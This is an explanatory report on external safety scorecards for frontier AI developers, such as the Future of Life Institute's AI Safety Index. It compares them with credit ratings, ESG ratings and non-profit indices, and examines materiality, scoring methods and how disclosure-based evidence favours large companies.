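# ESG ratings, credit ratings and corporate accountability indices as precedents for AI safety ratings

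## What are AI safety scorecards, and which older ratings do they resemble?

An AI safety scorecard is a published grade or ranking of AI developers' safety practices by an outside body. Most of the companies graded are frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of rivals in the United States, China and Europe. Scorecards first appeared in 2024, while the companies were publishing safety frameworks, which are policies that list the risks a developer tests for (such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks) and the steps it will take if a model reaches a danger threshold. Outsiders have few ways to check whether a company follows its framework, and a scorecard gives them a specialist's judgement in place of the company's own.

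Outsiders were grading companies long before AI existed. Investors have bought grades of corporate debt for more than a century, and ratings of companies' environmental and social records for several decades. Charities rank drug makers on how well they serve poor countries, and campaign groups score household brands on their treatment of farmers or forests. These older ratings have existed long enough for researchers to study their successes and failures.

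### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The most prominent AI scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, published its first index in November 2024, covering six companies. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July and covered nine. The Institute still listed it as current in early December 2026.

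The Institute chose the nine companies mainly by capability, using the 11 April 2026 standings on Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept the Chinese company DeepSeek for one more round although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten.

Staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk assessment has six indicators, on tests for dangerous capabilities and the role of outsiders in them. Current harms has nine, including results on public safety benchmarks, user privacy, and two new indicators on serious incidents and military use. Safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability have four each. Existential safety concerns a company's plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities, and governance and accountability covers legal structure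 and whistleblowing. Information sharing has ten, from the publication of models' standing instructions to lobbying on AI law. The Institute carried over the other 35 indicators from the previous edition so that readers could follow companies over time.

The evidence runs up to 3 June 2026. The companies themselves published most of it, and the rest includes news reports, benchmark results and answers to a survey that five of the nine companies returned. The Institute sorted the evidence into one grading sheet per domain. It also added notes on Chinese regulation, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and American state laws, as background for the reviewers, not as grading criteria.

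Seven volunteers graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Yi Zeng, who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains within their expertise, giving every company a letter from A to F against an absolute standard. Indicators have no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer may base a governance grade on a company's legal structure and another on its treatment of whistleblowers. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get the overall score. The four indicators on existential safety therefore count as much as the ten on information sharing. Individual reviewers' grades stay confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers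 behind a C agreed or were split.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
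| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The scores use the American school scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F, with 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus. The letters appear to round down. A C+ starts at 2.3, and the Institute's results table lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C, although it is a C+ in the accompanying text. If the table is right, OpenAI missed a C+, its grade in the previous edition, by 0.02 points, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. The gaps between groups deserve more attention than the individual letters. Three companies scored 2 or above, five scored below 1, and only Meta scored in between.

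The reviewers put Anthropic first mainly for its openness, its comparatively detailed framework and its governance. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh; the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and cited reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexualised images of minors. DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework. Existential safety was the industry's weakest domain, with six of the nine companies failing it and none scoring above a D+. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". The panel also criticised the top four companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause development. It repeated a complaint from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), that practice lags behind published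 policy.

### SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them for SaferAI against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 51%. The team published a quotation and a reason for every score, and disclosed that SaferAI had contributed to the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

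AI Lab Watch was one person's work. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described the site as unfunded and unaffiliated. Stein-Perlman listed actions that would make AI companies safer, grouped them into weighted categories and gave each company a percentage, but warned readers that he endorsed the words more than the numbers. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

The three scorecards are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI. It also used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research, though its own panel did all the grading. Agreement among the three about a company is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations would be.

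### Four older families

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower or a security is to default. John Moody started the business in 1909 with grades for American railroad bonds, and three firms now dominate it: Moody's, S&P Global and Fitch. Lenders, bond funds and banks use the grades, and financial regulators began writing them into their rules in the 1930s. Borrowers with low ratings pay more interest, and many pension funds and insurers face limits on buying debt rated below "investment grade". Since the 1970s, borrowers have usually paid for their own ratings.

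An ESG rating is a commercial score of a company on environmental, social and governance matters, sold mainly to investors. The industry grew out of research for ethical investors in the 1980s and became large only in the past fifteen years or so. Tayan's *ESG Ratings* describes dozens of competing providers. MSCI, one of the biggest, rates 8,500 companies on a seven-point scale from AAA to CCC that imitates credit ratings, while its competitor ISS grades from A+ to D-. The models use far more inputs than any AI scorecard: 300 indicators at FTSE Russell, 630 at Refinitiv and 1,000 data points at S&P Global. In one survey that Tayan cites, 88% of investment professionals used such ratings. A company with a low mark can lose its place in an ESG fund or stock index, and with it some demand for its shares. This affects the company less directly than a higher interest rate would, and Tayan's evidence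 on it comes from funds, where those with high sustainability ratings took in money and low-rated ones lost it.

A non-profit index is a ranking that a charity or research group publishes free of charge to change the conduct of the companies in it. The Access to Medicine Index, which a Dutch foundation first published in 2008, ranks large drug companies on what they do for patients in low- and middle-income countries. Ranking Digital Rights followed in 2015 with an index of internet and telecoms companies' policies on privacy and free expression, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has ranked AI developers on openness since 2023. Foundations and governments usually fund these indices. Investors, officials, campaigners and the companies' own sustainability staff read them. A low rank carries no direct financial penalty, but it leads investors and employees to ask awkward questions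 and lets rivals point to their higher rank.

Campaign scorecards are cruder and more pointed. A pressure group lists its demands and marks each company on whether it has met them. American groups had scored politicians' votes this way since the late 1940s, and the format spread widely to companies in the 2000s. The Human Rights Campaign has scored large American employers on their policies for gay and transgender staff since 2002, and Greenpeace began grading electronics makers on toxic chemicals and recycling in 2006. Shoppers, journalists, job-seekers and the group's supporters use the scores. A company with a low score risks bad publicity, sometimes backed by a petition or a boycott.

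| Rating | Object | Source of evidence | Who pays | Who uses the result | Legal force | Do later events test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Likelihood of default | Accounts and private information from the borrower | Usually the borrower | Lenders, bond funds, banks, regulators | Considerable, through financial rules; American law cut it back after 2008 | Yes: the borrower repays or defaults |
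| ESG ratings | Environmental, social and governance record, mostly as a financial risk | Company reports, official and charity data, news, questionnaires | Mostly investors | Fund managers, companies | None in itself | Partly, through fines, lawsuits and losses |
| Non-profit indices | Policy and practice on one public issue | Company documents, questionnaires, outside research | Foundations, governments | Investors, officials, campaigners, companies | None | Seldom, since many other causes affect the outcome |
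| Campaign scorecards | Compliance with a group's demands | Public documents, contact with the company | The group's donors | Supporters, shoppers, journalists, job-seekers | None | Only as to whether the company adopted the policy |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practice in six domains | Company documents, benchmarks, news, survey | The Institute; reviewers volunteer | Journalists, officials, the public, companies | None | For present harms, yes; for catastrophe, perhaps only once it has happened |
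| SaferAI's ratings | Commitments in safety frameworks | The frameworks alone | SaferAI | Regulators, investors, companies | None, though EU and Californian rules refer to the frameworks | Partly: a company can visibly break a commitment |
| AI Lab Watch | Action against extreme risks | Public information | Nobody; the author had no funding | Safety researchers, the public | None | As for the AI Safety Index |

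The AI scorecards resemble the non-profit indices in funding and legal force. The companies pay nothing, anyone can read the results, and no rule penalises a low grade. The Institute's index also partly resembles a campaign scorecard. One of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The scorecards resemble ESG ratings in that their evidence comes largely from the companies under review. They resemble credit ratings least. Defaults show whether a credit rater was too generous, usually within a few years. The risks that worry AI safety researchers most may give no such feedback, because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, some of the potential harms are irreversible.

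The comparison matters because AI safety scorecards are meant to influence companies through their reputations. Competition may reward profit over safety, and the Future of Life Institute says its Index counters this by making companies' practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Stelling and colleagues make a similar case for SaferAI's ratings and expect the pressure to be strongest where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The press has covered both sets of ratings. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported SaferAI's findings, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named the three companies with failing grades and those that had moved up or down the Institute's ranking.

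For a published grade to work, somebody whose opinion the company values has to read it and care about it. The company then has to change its conduct, though it might find it easier to improve its paperwork or put up with the embarrassment. The founders of the Access to Medicine Index relied on the same sequence with drug companies in 2008. The AI Safety Index has published four editions in less than two years, and new laws, lawsuits and changes of management were also putting pressure on the companies during that time. Its record is therefore little evidence yet of whether public grading works, but the older indices have been trying it for much longer.

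## Do ratings measure risk to the company or harm done by it?

Readers of a poor ESG grade need to know whether it reflects a risk to the company or harm to other people. The company may face a drought or a new law that will cut its profits, or its factory may be harming people downstream in ways that will never appear in its accounts.

Accountants call information material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on it, and the ESG industry has borrowed the word. Under financial materiality, also called single materiality, an issue is material if it affects the company's finances. Double materiality also includes issues through which the company affects people or the environment. Regulators and lawyers often call the financial view "outside in" and the impact view "inside out".

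### One factory, two scores

A hypothetical drinks company has a bottling plant in a dry region. The plant pumps a million cubic metres of water a year from an aquifer that also supplies the wells of nearby farming villages. The company has deep boreholes, a permit with twenty years left and a pipeline to a reservoir in case the boreholes fail. The water table is falling, and the villagers' shallower wells have begun to run dry.

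An analyst rating financial materiality asks whether water problems could stop production or raise costs. The permit and the pipeline make that unlikely, so she gives the company 8 out of 10. An analyst rating impact asks how many people are losing water, how badly they need it and whether the aquifer can recover, and he gives the company 2. Double materiality requires the company or its rater to address both questions but doesn't specify how to combine the answers. An average of 5 would hide both the company's low financial risk and the harm to the villagers.

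A company can also face high risk while doing little harm. A plant that cleans and returns nearly all its water, for example, may still have to close if the authorities ration supplies.

Harm to others sometimes becomes a financial cost to the company. In the Indian state of Kerala, a village council refused in 2003 to renew the licence of a Coca-Cola bottling plant at Plachimada, which residents blamed for depleting and polluting their groundwater. The plant stopped production in 2004 and never reopened. People who favour the financial test often cite this link, since a far-sighted investor would have worried about the villagers too. The link holds only where the people harmed can impose a cost on the company soon enough for an investor to care.

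### How MSCI builds its rating

MSCI's rating concerns a company's finances rather than the harm it does. MSCI (2026) currently defines the rating as an opinion on how well companies manage issues that "may result in financial losses or benefits to the company".

MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) sets out the steps, and a revision in March 2026 kept the main ones. Analysts judge every company on governance, which makes up at least a third of the rating, and on two to seven environmental and social issues, such as "water stress", that MSCI selects for its industry from a list of 27. For each issue, the analysts score the company's exposure to the risk and its management of the risk, both from 0 to 10. A highly exposed company needs stronger management to get the same score, while a company with little exposure is not marked down for doing little to manage the risk. The analysts then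 take a weighted average across the issues.

The last step compares the company with its industry. MSCI sets a low and a high benchmark from the scores of the company's peers and places the company between them on a new scale from 0 to 10:

adjusted score = 10 × (company's average − low benchmark) ÷ (high benchmark − low benchmark)

MSCI divides that scale into seven equal bands, one for each letter grade. If a company averages 5 and its industry's benchmarks are 3 and 6, its adjusted score is 6.7, an A. If the benchmarks are 4 and 8, its adjusted score is 2.5, a B, which puts it among the companies MSCI calls laggards. The methodology describes the ratings as "not absolute". An oil company can therefore earn a better rating than a software company while doing far more damage, because MSCI never compares the two.

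Harm affects MSCI's ratings indirectly. MSCI chooses the issues it rates in each industry based on how much damage the industry causes, such as carbon emissions or fatal accidents. It gives an issue more weight if the industry is a major contributor and the risk is likely to materialise soon. A high-impact, short-term issue counts three times as much as a low-impact, long-term one. In effect, MSCI uses an industry's harm to others to predict costs to the companies in it. Under its 2024 rules, MSCI also deducted more for a scandal that pointed to future financial risk than for one that only reflected recent conduct, and some scandals did not affect the rating at all.

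MSCI sells assessments of harm separately from its better-known letter rating. In its MSCI Controversies product, analysts grade incidents by the nature and scale of the alleged harm to society or the environment. These grades can affect the letter rating, since a company directly involved in an ongoing "very severe" case cannot hold an AAA.

### The McDonald's upgrade

*The ESG Mirage* (Simpson, Rathi and Kishan, 2021), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, showed how much MSCI's ratings could differ from what the public might expect. The reporters read MSCI's explanations for 155 upgrades it gave to large American companies in the S&P 500 index between January 2020 and June 2021. MSCI named a cut in total emissions as a key factor in only one of them. A companion Bloomberg article listed reasons that MSCI had cited at least once, including an annual staff survey, an anti-corruption policy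 and better protection of customer data. Environmental factors made up 26% of all those cited, and most of these concerned water. In those cases, MSCI was usually crediting companies with having enough water to keep operating, rather than with leaving enough for their neighbours.

McDonald's greenhouse gas emissions reached 54 million tons in 2019, more than those of Portugal or Hungary and about 7% higher than four years earlier. Most came from its supply chain, since McDonald's is one of the world's largest buyers of beef. In April 2021 MSCI upgraded the company's rating, citing its environmental practices, after dropping carbon emissions from the calculation. According to Simpson and colleagues, MSCI had concluded that climate change posed no risk to the company's profits and offered it no opportunities.

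The reporters looked only at upgrades, so their figures show what raised ratings over eighteen months, not what determined their level. Ilango (2023) noted in a Project Syndicate commentary that as many as half of the companies were upgraded because MSCI changed its method. The companion article disclosed that Bloomberg also sells its own ESG ratings. None of this affects the central finding, because MSCI accepted it.

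MSCI did not dispute that its ratings measure the world's potential effect on the company, and defended this approach as the most financially relevant. In an interview that Tayan quotes, its chief executive conceded that ordinary investors in ESG funds "for sure don't understand that". In *Climate Matters*, MSCI argued that "an ESG rating is not a climate metric". It weights climate heavily for oil producers, cement makers and electric utilities, whose profits depend on climate policy, and lightly elsewhere.

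The defence is coherent, but a rating built this way gives the least weight to harms where the law is weakest, which is also where the public most needs someone else to keep watch. Carbon counts against a cement maker because governments tax or cap its emissions. Few governments charge anyone for the methane from cattle, so beef emissions hardly affect a restaurant chain's profits or its rating.

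MSCI has since changed its scoring. The version in force since 23 March 2026 has a standard method for scoring how intensively companies use water and emit carbon, whether the trend is improving, and how good their targets are (MSCI, *ESG Ratings Model History*, 2026). Real reductions may now earn more credit than they did in 2021, but the aim of the ratings is the same. Two months after the change, in a rebuttal to an academic paper on its rating process, MSCI (2026) wrote that the ratings are "designed for one purpose", to measure resilience to financially material risks.

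MSCI's focus on risk to the company is typical of the industry. The *ESG Risk Ratings* from Sustainalytics, which Morningstar owns, measure how far ESG factors put a company's economic value at risk. ISS, by contrast, told customers that its ratings measured environmental or social impact. The EU's new law on ESG raters requires them to state whether a rating assesses risks, impacts or both.

### Reporting standards split the same way

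Raters depend heavily on what companies publish, and the bodies that write the rules for sustainability reports disagree about materiality too.

The investor camp began in the United States with the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB). In 2018 it published standards for 77 industries, each listing the few issues most likely to affect the finances of companies in that industry. In 2022 the foundation behind the international accounting rules absorbed SASB into its new International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which issued its first two standards in June 2023. These require a company to report sustainability information if leaving it out could influence investors, lenders or other creditors. Australia, Brazil and Japan have based national rules on the ISSB's standards.

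Companies that follow the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which dates from 1997, report on the topics where they have their most significant impacts on the economy, the environment and people, whether or not those impacts cost them anything. The European Union's Sustainability Reporting Standards, which the European Commission adopted in 2023, treat a topic as material if either the company's impact or the financial effect on the company is significant. A company assesses a harmful impact by how grave it is, how widely it spreads and how hard it would be to undo, and also by how likely it is if it has not yet happened. The drinks company would have to report its effect on the villagers' wells under GRI or the EU standards. Under the ISSB's standards, it could leave this out unless it expected a lawsuit, a lost permit or some other cost large enough to matter to investors.

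The EU has since exempted most of the roughly 50,000 companies originally required to do this. A law adopted in February 2026 limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. An April 2025 law had already given companies that had not started reporting two more years, and those still in scope will start with their 2027 financial year. Both laws kept double materiality. EFRAG, the body that drafts the standards, also kept it in its December 2025 proposal to cut the number of mandatory data points by 61%.

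### Which should a rater measure?

The best argument for the financial test is that it lets the rater measure everything in money. Dry wells, racial discrimination and a data leak have no common unit of harm, so anyone who adds them up must decide how much each matters, and another honest person would decide differently. Their costs to a company can at least be added together. Financial claims can also be checked. Tayan points out that if a rating measures risk, poorly rated companies should later suffer more lawsuits, regulatory violations or bankruptcies. A pension fund has a further reason to prefer this test, since its duty is usually to its members' retirement income.

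ESG ratings are harder to test against outcomes than they need to be. Credit ratings can be checked against defaults, but MSCI's ESG letter grades carry no stated probability of loss, and a claim about "resilience" over an unspecified long term is hard to prove wrong.

Some harms are easier to measure than risks to the company. Tons of methane and cubic metres of groundwater, for example, are easier to count than the effect of some future regulation on profits. The difficulty is in adding different harms together, which a rater can avoid by publishing them separately. The law firm Cadwalader (2022) considered it a significant shortcoming that most ESG ratings neglect a company's impact. It also argued that a company's harm to others can become material to investors through lost customers, damaged reputation and regulatory scrutiny.

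The strongest reason to measure harm is that managers already have every reason to worry about the company's own losses, but nobody inside the company has a comparable incentive to measure the losses that fall on others. Outside scrutiny therefore adds most there. Many readers also think ratings measure harm, and Tayan suggests that most individual investors understand ESG quality as "doing good". Either test can be legitimate if the rater is candid about which one it uses. The McDonald's upgrade was embarrassing largely because MSCI's customers and the savers behind them had different tests in mind.

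### Two possible ratings of AI developers

The AI Safety Index mainly assesses the harm that companies could do to others, since most victims of the dangers it covers would be outsiders. A lender, a shareholder or an insurer deciding what to charge a developer for liability cover would need a different rating, one that included copyright claims, customer lawsuits, fines, outages and the theft of valuable models.

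A rating of risk to the company and a rating of harm done by it could rank the same companies differently. Anthropic came first in the Summer 2026 Index, but in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Mistral came last, but it has far fewer users than the large American companies and so fewer potential claimants. An insurer might reasonably charge Mistral less. Some precautions, such as good security around a model, would improve both ratings.

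The two kinds of rating would differ most over catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $5 billion a year. The expected loss to the company's owners is at most $50 million, because bankruptcy would cancel the rest of the liability, and an insurer's exposure stops at the limit of its policy. A rating based on the company's losses would count this danger at one hundredth of its size or less. For human extinction, the liability would be zero in practice, because nobody would be left to sue. Rating financial risk works tolerably for harms that courts and regulators can charge to a company afterwards, but it fails for the harms of greatest concern in the Index.

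MSCI's practice of rating companies relative to their peers would also distort an AI scorecard. The Index's reviewers grade against an absolute standard, which is why no company scored above a C+. MSCI's formula, applied to the same nine scores with Mistral's 0.33 as the low benchmark and Anthropic's 2.66 as the high one, would give Anthropic an AAA, OpenAI and Google DeepMind an AA each, and Meta a BB, without any change in the companies' safety. MSCI's own benchmarks are less crude, and it attaches extra conditions to an AAA.

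## What evidence do the scores rest on, and which companies does it favour?

Whether a rater chooses to measure risk or harm, it needs facts about the company, and most of them come from the company itself. For example, suppose the drinks company with the deep boreholes is British, is listed in London, and in 2026 receives two of the best-known questionnaires, one from CDP and one from S&P Global.

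### The CDP questionnaire

CDP began in 2000 as the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies on behalf of investors. In June 2026 CDP announced that it would split into a charitable foundation and a commercial company backed by the private equity firm Permira, but this year's questionnaire went ahead.

CDP's request goes to a company's board as a letter. More than 540 financial institutions with over $110 trillion in assets backed the 2026 request, which went to more than 43,000 companies, according to CDP's *Letter to the Board*. Large customers can also ask their suppliers to answer. Companies don't have to reply, but CDP lists every company its investors have asked, including those that refuse.

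Companies pay a fee to answer CDP's questionnaires. The British price is £2,450, according to CDP's *FAQs*, or £5,985 for a package that includes a supporter's badge, a quotation from a CDP director and a comparison with ten competitors. The lowest rate in India and much of the developing world is $1,175. Within a country, a firm that fills in the short questionnaire for small businesses pays as much as a multinational. The fee does not depend on the grade, though it gives CDP an interest in persuading companies to take part.

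Every company answers CDP's questions on climate change, and the drinks company also has to answer on water. CDP adds questions on water or forests if a requester wants them, if the company's industry has a large effect on either, or if the company itself reports a substantial issue.

CDP then marks the response at four levels. The D level measures how complete the answers are, and nearly every question carries points for it. The C level measures how thoroughly the company has assessed the effect of environmental issues on its business, whether or not it has acted on them. The B level requires evidence that the company manages its impact, and the A level requires it to show best practice. Each level has its own points, and a company must pass one level before the next one counts. Under the rules in CDP (2024), a company needed 80% of a level's points to pass it on climate or water. CDP called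 those thresholds provisional and could move them until it released the scores. A company must also meet "essential criteria" to reach a level, however many points it has.

Suppose the drinks company earns 90% of the points for completeness, 84% for awareness and 60% for management. Under the 2024 thresholds it gets a B. If it had left more questions blank and earned only 78% for completeness, it would have got a D, even with excellent water management.

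CDP bases its scores almost entirely on companies' own responses. It ignores web links and attachments unless its method asks for them, and considers significant outside information only when deciding on the top grades. Software does most of the marking, and trained partner firms help with the written answers. In 2024 CDP stated that neither it nor those partners verified what companies told them. The villagers' dry wells would therefore count against the drinks company only if it reported them or came close to an A.

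CDP says its scores measure the quality and maturity of disclosure "rather than absolute environmental performance". In its guidance on EU consumer law, it advises companies not to call their scores "verified" or "certified".

Until recently, CDP gave an F to companies that ignored investors' requests to disclose, which looked like a judgement on their conduct. It now marks them "Did not disclose" and explains that the label does not reflect their environmental record. Companies responding for the first time can keep their scores off the website, so the public list omits some first-time respondents.

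CDP released its 2026 results in the first week of December. According to Sustainability Online's *Small group of businesses taking the lead on environmental stewardship, says CDP* (2026), 5% of the companies it assessed earned an A for climate, 2% for water and 0.3% for forests. A quarter received a C or a D for climate.

### The S&P Global questionnaire

S&P Global runs the Corporate Sustainability Assessment alongside its credit ratings. The assessment has 62 versions, one for each industry, and S&P Global says each has roughly 100 to 130 questions. Up to half of a version's questions are specific to its industry. Analysts score each question out of 100, combine the questions into criteria such as "Water", and combine the criteria into a total using weights that differ by industry. If water carried 10% of the total for drinks makers and 1% for software companies, a 40-point improvement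 on water would add 4 points to a drinks maker's score and 0.4 to a software company's. S&P Global reviews the weights and questions every year, so a company's score can change even if its answers stay the same.

Unlike MSCI with its letter rating, S&P Global sets its weights by considering both the effect on the company's value and the effect on society. S&P Global's *Annual Scoring & Methodology Review* (2024) reports that the 2024 questionnaire merged two older water questions into one, which asks whether a company's risk assessment covers its dependence on water and the impact on local people. The drinks company would have to consider the villagers to answer fully, but it earns its points for the assessment and could earn them even if the wells stayed dry.

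S&P Global demands more proof than CDP. For some questions, analysts give credit only for public information, either on the company's website or in a few accepted places such as its CDP response. For others, a company can submit internal documents but gets extra credit for public ones. S&P Global plans to move questions from the second group into the first. On a question that requires public information, a drinks company with a sound but unpublished water plan may score zero while a rival with a weaker published plan does well. The rule makes sense because outsiders can check a published plan and hold the company to it, but it also means the score partly measures whether a company publishes.

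Language can also put companies at a disadvantage. S&P Global works in English and relies on the company to translate or summarise private documents. CDP scores responses only if they are written in English, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish or Portuguese, so a German company has to answer in a foreign language to get a score.

Besides the questionnaire, S&P Global uses what it calls the Media and Stakeholder Analysis, in which its analysts follow reports of scandals. A serious case can lower a company's score. ISS also combines companies' own data with information from the media, charities and government agencies. The dry wells could affect the score this way if a journalist or campaign group took up the villagers' case. Famous companies attract more attention from journalists and campaigners, so the check on controversies probably works against them, although the questionnaire favours them.

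A company that does not complete S&P Global's questionnaire still gets a score, which analysts base on its public documents, and it can still enter S&P Global's stock indices. The published ESG Score can also contain modelled values where information is missing. The CSA Score is the same score without the modelling, and S&P Global uses it to choose the companies for its Sustainability Yearbook. Only companies that take part can add private evidence, but S&P Global reserves the right in its *CSA UoIP Addendum Data Points of Capital Market Interest 2026* (2026) to republish certain answers on its paid platforms, even if the company has marked them confidential.

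### Filling the gaps

When the drinks company's competitors don't disclose, CDP reports that they didn't, while S&P Global still gives them a numerical score. Raters face a smaller version of this choice when a company leaves out a single figure. They can count the gap as zero, assume the industry average, estimate the figure from similar companies or drop the indicator. *Four Things No One Will Tell You About ESG Data* (Kotsantonis and Serafeim, 2019) lists gap-filling among the causes of large and poorly explained differences between raters.

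The choice can reverse the ranking of two companies. In the table below, a rater scores the drinks company and a smaller rival from 0 to 100 on three equally weighted indicators. The rival scores higher on two of them but has published nothing on workplace injuries, where the industry average is 40.

| Company | Emissions | Packaging | Injuries | Score if a gap counts as zero | Score if a gap takes the industry average | Score if the indicator is dropped |
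|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks company | 55 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smaller rival | 75 | 65 | No data | 47 | 60 | 70 |

The drinks company ranks higher under the first rule and lower under the other two. The rival needs only 11 points on injuries to overtake it, so assuming almost any score above zero reverses the ranking. The rival's real injury score might be 5 or 90, and the three rules provide no evidence of which.

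Each rule also changes what companies choose to publish. If the rater fills gaps with an industry average of 40, a company that would score 20 on injuries does better by publishing nothing. Marking gaps as zero removes that incentive. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately gave a more general defence of treating silence harshly. If readers assume that a silent company is average, every better-than-average company has a reason to publish. The companies that remain silent are then worse on average, so readers lower their assumption, and the best of that group now have a reason to publish too. Eventually only the worst companies stay silent, so readers are right to think badly of them.

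The argument depends on companies knowing their own figures and being able to publish them at little cost. It does not apply to a small bottler that has never counted its injuries in the required format. The rater would penalise the bottler for lacking a reporting department, which may or may not be related to how dangerous its machinery is.

A rater may use more than one rule for missing information. CDP gives no points for an unanswered question, and S&P Global gives none when a question lacks the public evidence it requires, but S&P Global's ESG Score uses a model to fill some gaps. ISS STOXX's *E&S Disclosure QualityScore* (2026) uses no estimates, which suits a product designed to rate disclosure. An investor who compares scores from several raters is therefore also comparing how they treat missing information.

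### Do the scores favour large companies?

Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2020), in *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, compared companies' scores in ASSET4, a large database then owned by Thomson Reuters, with their size, their resources for supplying ESG data, and the amount of such data available about them. Companies with more of each tended to score higher. The researchers questioned whether the ratings gave ethical investors the information they needed or mainly gave an advantage to companies with more resources. Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel (2023) still found a bias towards larger companies after the database's new owner, Refinitiv, had revised the method. Lopez-de-Silanes, McCahery and Pudschedl (2020), in *ESG Performance and Disclosure*, found that companies with fuller disclosure tended to have higher scores.

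Many of the metrics behind ESG ratings favour large companies. The OECD's *Behind ESG Ratings* (2025) examined more than 2,000 metrics from eight rating products and found that most recorded policies and activities, which companies report themselves, rather than results. A human rights policy takes about as much work to write for 500 employees as for 50,000, so the larger company gets the same points for a hundredth of the work per employee.

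CDP's figures suggest that large companies also answer more often. In 2025, 75% of S&P 500 companies responded, as did 78% of the STOXX Europe 600 and 97% of Japan's Nikkei 225. About 22,100 companies responded overall, some of them without a request from investors. If investors approached about as many companies in 2025 as in 2026, at most half of those they approached replied.

The lack of common reporting rules adds to the problem. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* that sustainability reporting is compulsory in only a few places, and that companies elsewhere often treat it as public relations. Even companies that want to report well may lack the systems to collect the data. Raters also tend to disagree more about companies that disclose more, so more reporting does not solve the problem.

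In a blog post, S&P Global (2026) acknowledged that critics accuse many ratings of rewarding "tick-box" disclosure and "sometimes favoring reporting maturity over underlying performance". It said its assessment had long dealt with these problems through a stable method, transparent scoring, double materiality, limits on sudden changes in scores and yearly outside assurance. These features are valuable, but a stable and transparent method can still give a company points for the number of policies it publishes.

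The best defence of the ratings is that large companies may manage ESG issues better. A multinational can afford a full-time safety engineer for each plant and a team to inspect suppliers. Regulators and campaigners watch it closely, and one scandal can damage its brands in many countries. If so, a rating that ignored size would be less accurate. The correlation between size and score in Drempetic and colleagues' study fits this explanation as well as it fits bias, and both probably contribute.

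The scoring rules show that at least part of large companies' advantage is artificial, though how much is harder to establish. When S&P Global refuses points for an unpublished plan, or a few blank answers hold a company down to a D at CDP, the score is lower even though the company's operations are the same. To measure the effect, a researcher would need data that does not come from the companies' own reporting, such as regulators' inspections or satellite readings of methane, and would have to check whether large companies still came out ahead. Without such a check, a large company with an impressive report can score well while breaking the law, as Volkswagen did during its emissions fraud.

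Easier reporting might narrow the gap. In 2026 CDP began introducing an AI tool that reads a company's existing documents and suggests answers to the questionnaire. This helps firms that have the documents but lack the staff, but not firms that never measured their emissions. This year CDP also opened a separate A grade for small and medium-sized businesses, for climate only, and warns that it is not equivalent to the A for large companies.

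### The AI Safety Index survey

The AI Safety Index, which rates nine companies, faces the same problems. On 20 April 2026 the Future of Life Institute emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions on matters they seldom discuss in public. Sixteen questions concerned whistleblowing policies, and others covered outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time since the first edition that xAI had not replied.

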